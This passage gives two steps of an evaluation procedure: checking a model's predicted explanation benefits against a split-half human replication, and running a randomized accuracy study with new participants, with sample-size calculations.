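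4. **Compare the model with a repeat human study.** Where human data on similar explanations exist, split the participants at random into two halves and measure how much the gains differ between them. Two full-sized studies would differ by about 1.4 times less. The model should come about that close to the human gains, and closer than a forecast that no explanation has any effect.

5. **Measure accuracy with new people.** Assign them at random to the remaining explanations or to none, and score their answers instead of asking which explanation they prefer. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 independent answers per condition, and more if each person gives several. Model predictions with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to about 1,100, and a correlation of 0.29 to about 1,340. If the explainer is retrained afterwards, repeat this step.
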